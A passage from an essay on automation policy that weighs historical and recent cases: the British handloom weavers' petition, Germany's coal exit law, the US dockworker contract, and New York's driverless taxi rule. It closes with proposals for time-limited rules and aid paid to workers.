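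A country that slowed automation in insurance claims handling, taxi rides or hospital care would have higher prices, but it wouldn't lose the whole industry to a foreign rival. Its legislature can require every insurer that sells policies in the country to follow the same rule, wherever the insurer's computers are, and taxi rides and hospital care are hard to import. The country might still fall behind in making the technology if local firms could not learn from using it.

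Rivals may also slow down. If Chinese officials carry out the State Council's guidelines on the pace of AI, American restraint would do less harm than ITIF fears. An agreement between the two countries could reduce the harm further, though each would have a reason to cheat in industries where being first brings a lasting advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of Americans thought it highly important that the government compete with China on AI.

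Ngo's argument about autonomy supports ITIF on military supplies, since a country that can't make its own drones may have to give in to one that can. That is a good reason to automate drone factories quickly, but it has little bearing on who should check home insurance claims.

### Four decisions about disappearing work

Actual decisions show how these problems combine. None of the following cases is a controlled test, because nobody knows what would have happened otherwise.

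British handloom cotton weavers petitioned Parliament for a minimum wage when their pay fell. In May 1808 a minister, George Rose, introduced a bill but withdrew it after strong opposition in the House of Commons. Opponents argued that fixing wages would interfere with free trade in labour and harm the weavers themselves. Few weavers could vote, and Manchester, the centre of the trade, had no member of Parliament of its own.

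At first, war and an influx of new workers hurt the weavers more than machines did. War had disrupted exports, and the trade was easy to learn, so many people had entered it while wages were high. Power looms spread later, from a few thousand in the 1810s to about 100,000 in the early 1830s. By then, a weaver who might have earned 20 shillings a week early in the century often earned six or seven.

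A minimum wage might not have saved the weavers. Merchants might have hired fewer of them, and the higher cost of hand-weaving would have made power looms more attractive, whereas an automation tax would have made them less so. But Parliament, which appealed to freedom when it refused to set a minimum wage, did not respect that freedom itself. The Combination Acts made it a crime for workers to band together to raise their wages, so the weavers had to bargain one by one. In 1809 the Commons also voted £10,000 to Edmund Cartwright for inventing a power loom. Cotton cloth became cheap and the industry grew greatly, which served prosperity, but most of the weavers received no state help except poor relief.

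Germany's 2020 coal exit law was meant to cut carbon emissions, and its makers also promised fairness to the mining regions. A commission that included unions, companies, environmental groups and the regions had agreed on the main points in 2019, with one vote against. The law ends coal power by 2038 at the latest. The government promised up to €40bn for the regions, about €4.35bn for the companies that mine and burn lignite, and an income for older workers until their pensions begin.

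About 20,000 people worked directly in lignite, so the regional money alone comes to about €2m for each of those jobs. The comparison is a little unfair, because the money also pays for railways and research institutes that serve everyone in the regions. Still, German economists have complained that some projects have little to do with replacing coal jobs. The payments to companies are harder to defend, because rising carbon prices might have closed some of the plants anyway. The European Commission also investigated whether the compensation was too high.

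The policy has protected workers' security well so far. After German reunification, the East German lignite industry shed more than 100,000 jobs within a few years. Under the current coal exit, many miners can keep their jobs until they retire. The result for the regions is less clear. The far-right AfD, which opposes the exit, came first across the eastern coalfield of Lusatia in the 2025 federal election. People there have other grievances as well, but the money evidently won little goodwill.

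In February 2025, dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts ratified a six-year contract that rules out fully automated terminals and raises their basic pay by 62 percent. Employers and the union made this decision, not a legislature, so it is close to the planning by organised industries that Hayek distrusted. Importers and consumers will pay for it, though they had no part in the negotiations.

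The contract clearly gives dockworkers security, and it ends in 2030, when both sides can reconsider. It does less for fairness, because the jobs are well paid and many of the people who pay for them earn less. How much those people will pay is uncertain, since the US Government Accountability Office reported in 2024 that automation had mixed effects on port performance.

**Driverless taxis in New York, 2026.** New York law requires a driver to keep a hand on the steering wheel. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial driverless taxis outside New York City, and in February she withdrew the plan because it lacked support in the legislature. Groups representing drivers had opposed it.

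Taxi drivers kept their work, and many of them have little else to fall back on. But the rule they relied on is an old safety rule, and safety may now be a reason to change it. Researchers at Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis, reported in 2025 that across 57 million miles its cars had about 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. If that holds in New York, protecting the drivers' jobs leaves pedestrians and passengers at greater risk of serious injury. Keeping the rule also gave drivers no training, income or date by which to prepare.

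| Decision | Value claimed for it | Who bears the cost | Did it serve that value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum wage for weavers | Free trade in labour, prosperity | Weavers | Prosperity yes, freedom only in part |
| German coal exit | Climate, fairness to regions | Taxpayers | Security yes, regional renewal uncertain |
| Dock contract | Security for dockworkers | Importers and consumers | Yes, until 2030 |
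| New York's rule on driverless taxis | Safety, drivers' jobs | Passengers, perhaps pedestrians | Jobs for now, safety doubtful |

### Rules that make failure less likely

The German law and the dock contract have end dates, but the New York rule does not. With an end date, workers know how long they have, and supporters of a limit have to defend it again. Governments can also move the date when circumstances change. In 2022 the German government and the energy company RWE agreed to bring the exit in the Rhineland forward to 2030. However, the group that a limit protects will lobby to extend it. A limit that eases automatically each year, as the best automation taxes do in the models, is harder to extend quietly than one that expires all at once.

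A published reason makes it possible to check whether a policy works. If New York's legislators said they were keeping the rule to protect drivers, someone could ask how many drivers it protects, what it costs per driver and whether cash would serve them better. As long as the stated reason is safety, the legislators don't have to answer those questions. If Parliament had been required to publish its reasons in 1808 and had claimed to leave wages to free bargaining, it would have had to explain why it punished weavers for bargaining together.

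Money is also better spent on workers than on firms or particular jobs. The German payments to older miners replaced income they would otherwise have lost, while the payments to companies may have rewarded owners for closing plants that were already losing value. Aid to workers is also better for outsiders, because it doesn't stop an employer from hiring someone new. Voters may accept it more readily too, if they are as reluctant to reward managers as the people in Di Tella and Rodrik's experiment.

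A law on these lines could require the insurer to give a year's notice and pay $40 per customer into a fund before the software goes live. It would apply to every company that sells policies in the country. Officials would only have to compare each clerk's pay before and after, using tax records, and would not have to judge whether the software was worth installing. The law would lapse after ten years unless legislators renewed it, with a public report on what had happened to the clerks. An insurer might try to avoid the law by dismissing its clerks a few months before buying the software, so the law would also have to cover layoffs in the year or two before installation.
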